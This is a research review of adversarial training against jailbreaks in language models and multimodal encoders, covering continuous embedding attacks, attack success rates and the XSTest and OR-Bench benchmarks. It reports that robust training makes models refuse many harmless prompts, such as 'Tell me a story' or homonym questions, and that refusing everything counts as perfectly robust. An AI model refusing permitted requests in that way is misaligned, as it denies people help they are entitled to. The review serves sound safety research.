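Searching for the most damaging text during training is slow. An early method, R2D2, needed 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, cut this to 20 by attacking embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns tokens into. Unlike text, these vectors can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can. The attack follows the gradient, much like PGD, and may shift each vector by a length of at most ε. For Mistral-7B, ε was 5% of the vectors' average length.

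Leaving out weights and cut-offs, continuous adversarial training (CAT) minimises

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where f is the probability the model gives to an answer. Here x is a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer, and δ is the shift that makes ŷ most likely. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests with good answers, because otherwise it could satisfy the first two by refusing everything.

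The shifted vectors usually match no real token, so typed text can't produce them. Training against them still made models more resistant to attacks that use real text. On Mistral-7B, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5% for an attack that adds text, but only from 90% to 77.5% for one that rephrases the request. Fu and Wang (2026) partly explain this transfer in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. For a simplified transformer that learns regression tasks, they proved an upper bound on the error under input attacks, and the bound falls as training allows larger shifts in the embeddings.

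### How to measure over-refusal

A language model can score well on exams and still refuse harmless requests. Chatbots receive each request inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks it as part of a conversation. Safety tests use the template, but the standard versions of exams such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, do not. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above a similar model without such training, but answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests in chat format. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request phrased with "Could you please" at the start, apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands.

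Two benchmarks measure these false refusals more systematically. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about "killing" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They attribute most false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning models react too strongly to certain words. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones. A question about killing someone might become one about making a prop knife for a play. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts, so a model can't score well by answering everything.

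*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting easy for the newest models, though it is still hard for adversarially trained ones.

### Scores before and after training

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) tested two models before and after two kinds of adversarial training. Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) applies CAT to many generated wordings of each harmful request. Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives the plain harmful request while the model in training receives the attacked version, and training moves the model's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

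| Model | Training | Harmful requests on which some attack succeeded | MMLU | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

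MMLU scores fell by less than two points in every case, while the share of safe prompts answered fell by 34 to 53 points. On Qwen, the more robust model refused more often. On Llama, ASD was better than DAT on both measures. However, ASD's training data included 500 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, which may explain why it didn't refuse more often.

These figures are comparable only within one study. Hu and colleagues measured 66.0% compliance for the same original Llama model, not 80.0%, and found DAT more robust than the table shows. In their tests, CAT and DAT both lowered Llama's compliance to 46.4%, but at least one attack succeeded on 88% of harmful requests after CAT and only 36% after DAT. Using more wordings of each request made the model more robust to the kind of attacks DAT generates and changed compliance little. More varied data can therefore improve this tradeoff, as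 extra images did for classifiers.

Multiple-choice scores are also a poor measure of written answers. Fu and Wang used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with an older model's answers. A win rate of 50% means the judge rates the two models as equal.

| Model | Win rate before CAT | Win rate after CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% |
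| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% |

Their own method, which also evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, improves the tradeoff for some models but not others. It raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1%, but all six attacks succeeded more often than after CAT. On Llama-2, it made every attack less successful and lowered the win rate by less than two points. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell further, to 29.7%.

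A low win rate could come from refusals or poor answers, and at least some of the loss comes from poorer answers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that Mistral-7B answered all 40 harmless requests both before and after CAT, yet its score on MT-Bench, which rates written answers out of 10, fell from 6.74 to 5.81.

Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model's scores, so the fairest baseline is the same fine-tuning without attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this control for a variant of their method that needs no ordinary training data. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2B gained 9.4 points without attacks and lost 2.6 with them, a difference of 12 points. But Phi-3-mini scored 2.6 points higher with attacks than without. Opposite results from two small models can't establish how much the attacks reduce ordinary performance.

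Some safety training for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appears to reduce ordinary performance less. *AdvChain* (2025) trains them on examples of correcting mistaken reasoning, including needless hesitation. Qwen3-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 97.0% to 96.2%, and its coding score fell from 53.0% to 52.4%. Over-refusal was lower than with conventional safety training. Unlike CAT, however, the method doesn't search for a worst-case attack at each training step.

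### Do safer models refuse more?

Over-refusal and safety were almost unrelated across the 21 open-weight models that Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of giving harmful answers to toxic ones was −0.03. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.3% and 29.7%, which is consistent with a tradeoff. But Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.8% and 0.2%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.7% and 11.7%).

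This doesn't contradict the before-and-after results. Comparing models of different overall quality can hide a tradeoff that exists within each one, as happened in RobustBench, where clean and robust accuracy rose together over time. The audit also measures something easier than adversarial robustness. Qwen2.5-7B almost never gave harmful answers to the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but in Fu and Wang's tests, an attack that adds text succeeded against it 71% of the time before CAT. The tested models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, are well behind today's strongest systems.

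### A stricter threshold or lost features?

Robust training could increase refusals by lowering the model's threshold for refusing or by making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Only the second resembles the explanation proposed for images, in which robust training stops a network from using brittle features that help on unaltered inputs.

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those that score above 0. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones that look alarming, so the model misclassifies 16% of each group. An attacker who can lower the score of a harmful request by 1 gets half of them answered. Lowering the threshold to −1 reduces that to 16%, but the model then refuses half the harmless requests, even though it can tell the groups apart as well as before. If the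 model had instead stopped using some useful cues, the centres might move to +0.5 and −0.5, and no threshold could keep both error rates below 31%, even without an attacker.

The results of Akhondzadeh and colleagues mostly fit a change of threshold, which makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. When they repeatedly sent Qwen unaltered harmful requests, the share that ever got a harmful answer fell from 29% to 1% after ASD training. The share of safe XSTest prompts it didn't answer rose from 16% to 69%. If the model had merely become worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones, more harmful requests should have got harmful answers too.

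Refusal also depends heavily on how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour on ordinary prompts. After one round of ASD, Llama answered 75.6% of safe XSTest prompts with this constraint and none without it. Refusing everything is a perfectly robust policy, much like the constant answer that very small MNIST networks learned under adversarial training.

But the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because refusals rose unevenly. After ASD, Qwen refused 68% of safe prompts containing a harmless homonym, up from 8%, and 64% of those with figurative language, up from 4%. Refusals of questions about public information rose only from 8% to 16%. Each category has just 25 prompts, but the differences are large. They suggest training gave alarming words more weight, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that the errors don't identify the mechanism. If so, the model came to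 rely more on a crude cue rather than giving up a subtle and accurate one.

The evidence on refusals favours a stricter threshold, probably combined with too much weight on certain words, and gives little support to the loss of brittle features. The stable exam scores are weak evidence about whether such features are lost, because the training attacks only harmful requests and the model can keep the brittle cues it uses to answer science questions. A direct test would compare how often the model refuses safe prompts and complies with unsafe ones, without attacks and at several thresholds, before and after training. XSTest's unsafe prompts would allow this, but Hu and colleagues and Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the benchmark only to measure compliance with the safe ones.

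Work on over-refusal also treats it as a failure to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which better training can reduce. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains a model to make its representations of toxic prompts less similar to those of prompts that only look toxic. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models to consider unsafe readings of an ambiguous request without letting those readings determine the answer.

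### Robust image encoders

Language models that also accept pictures resemble image classifiers more closely, because an attacker can change the pixels within the usual ℓ∞ budget. Many of them use the image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to turn a picture into numbers the language model can process. Attacking the encoder alone can ruin the output. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score fell from 121.3 to 12.9 at a budget of 4/255.

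An early method for making the encoder robust, TeCoA, fine-tunes it to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. This can fit the encoder too closely to the ImageNet categories. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE that needs no labels. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{0}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. The attack pushes the new encoder's output as far as it can from the original output for the clean picture, and training pulls it back. Because the output format stays the same, engineers can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) likewise fine-tunes the encoder once and then tests it on classification, captioning and questions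 about pictures.

FARE is designed to preserve the original encoder's output on clean images, so it faces the same conflict between accuracy and robustness as image classifiers if part of that output depends on non-robust features. Classifying a photograph doesn't involve refusal, so a stricter refusal threshold can't explain a loss of accuracy on that task.

The robust encoders still fail often, even at small attack budgets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that a medium-sized CLIP model averaged 56.1% clean accuracy and 33.6% accuracy under AutoAttack across 14 datasets, at a budget of 1/255. Its method fine-tunes on attacked web images with their captions, as in CLIP's original training. Using the same kind of loss on ImageNet alone improved neither clean accuracy nor robustness, so narrow training data probably accounts for part of what robust encoders lose.

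Training these encoders to resist small pixel changes also doesn't make them more reliable under natural changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on naturally occurring difficult pictures in classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) and question answering. The robust versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.
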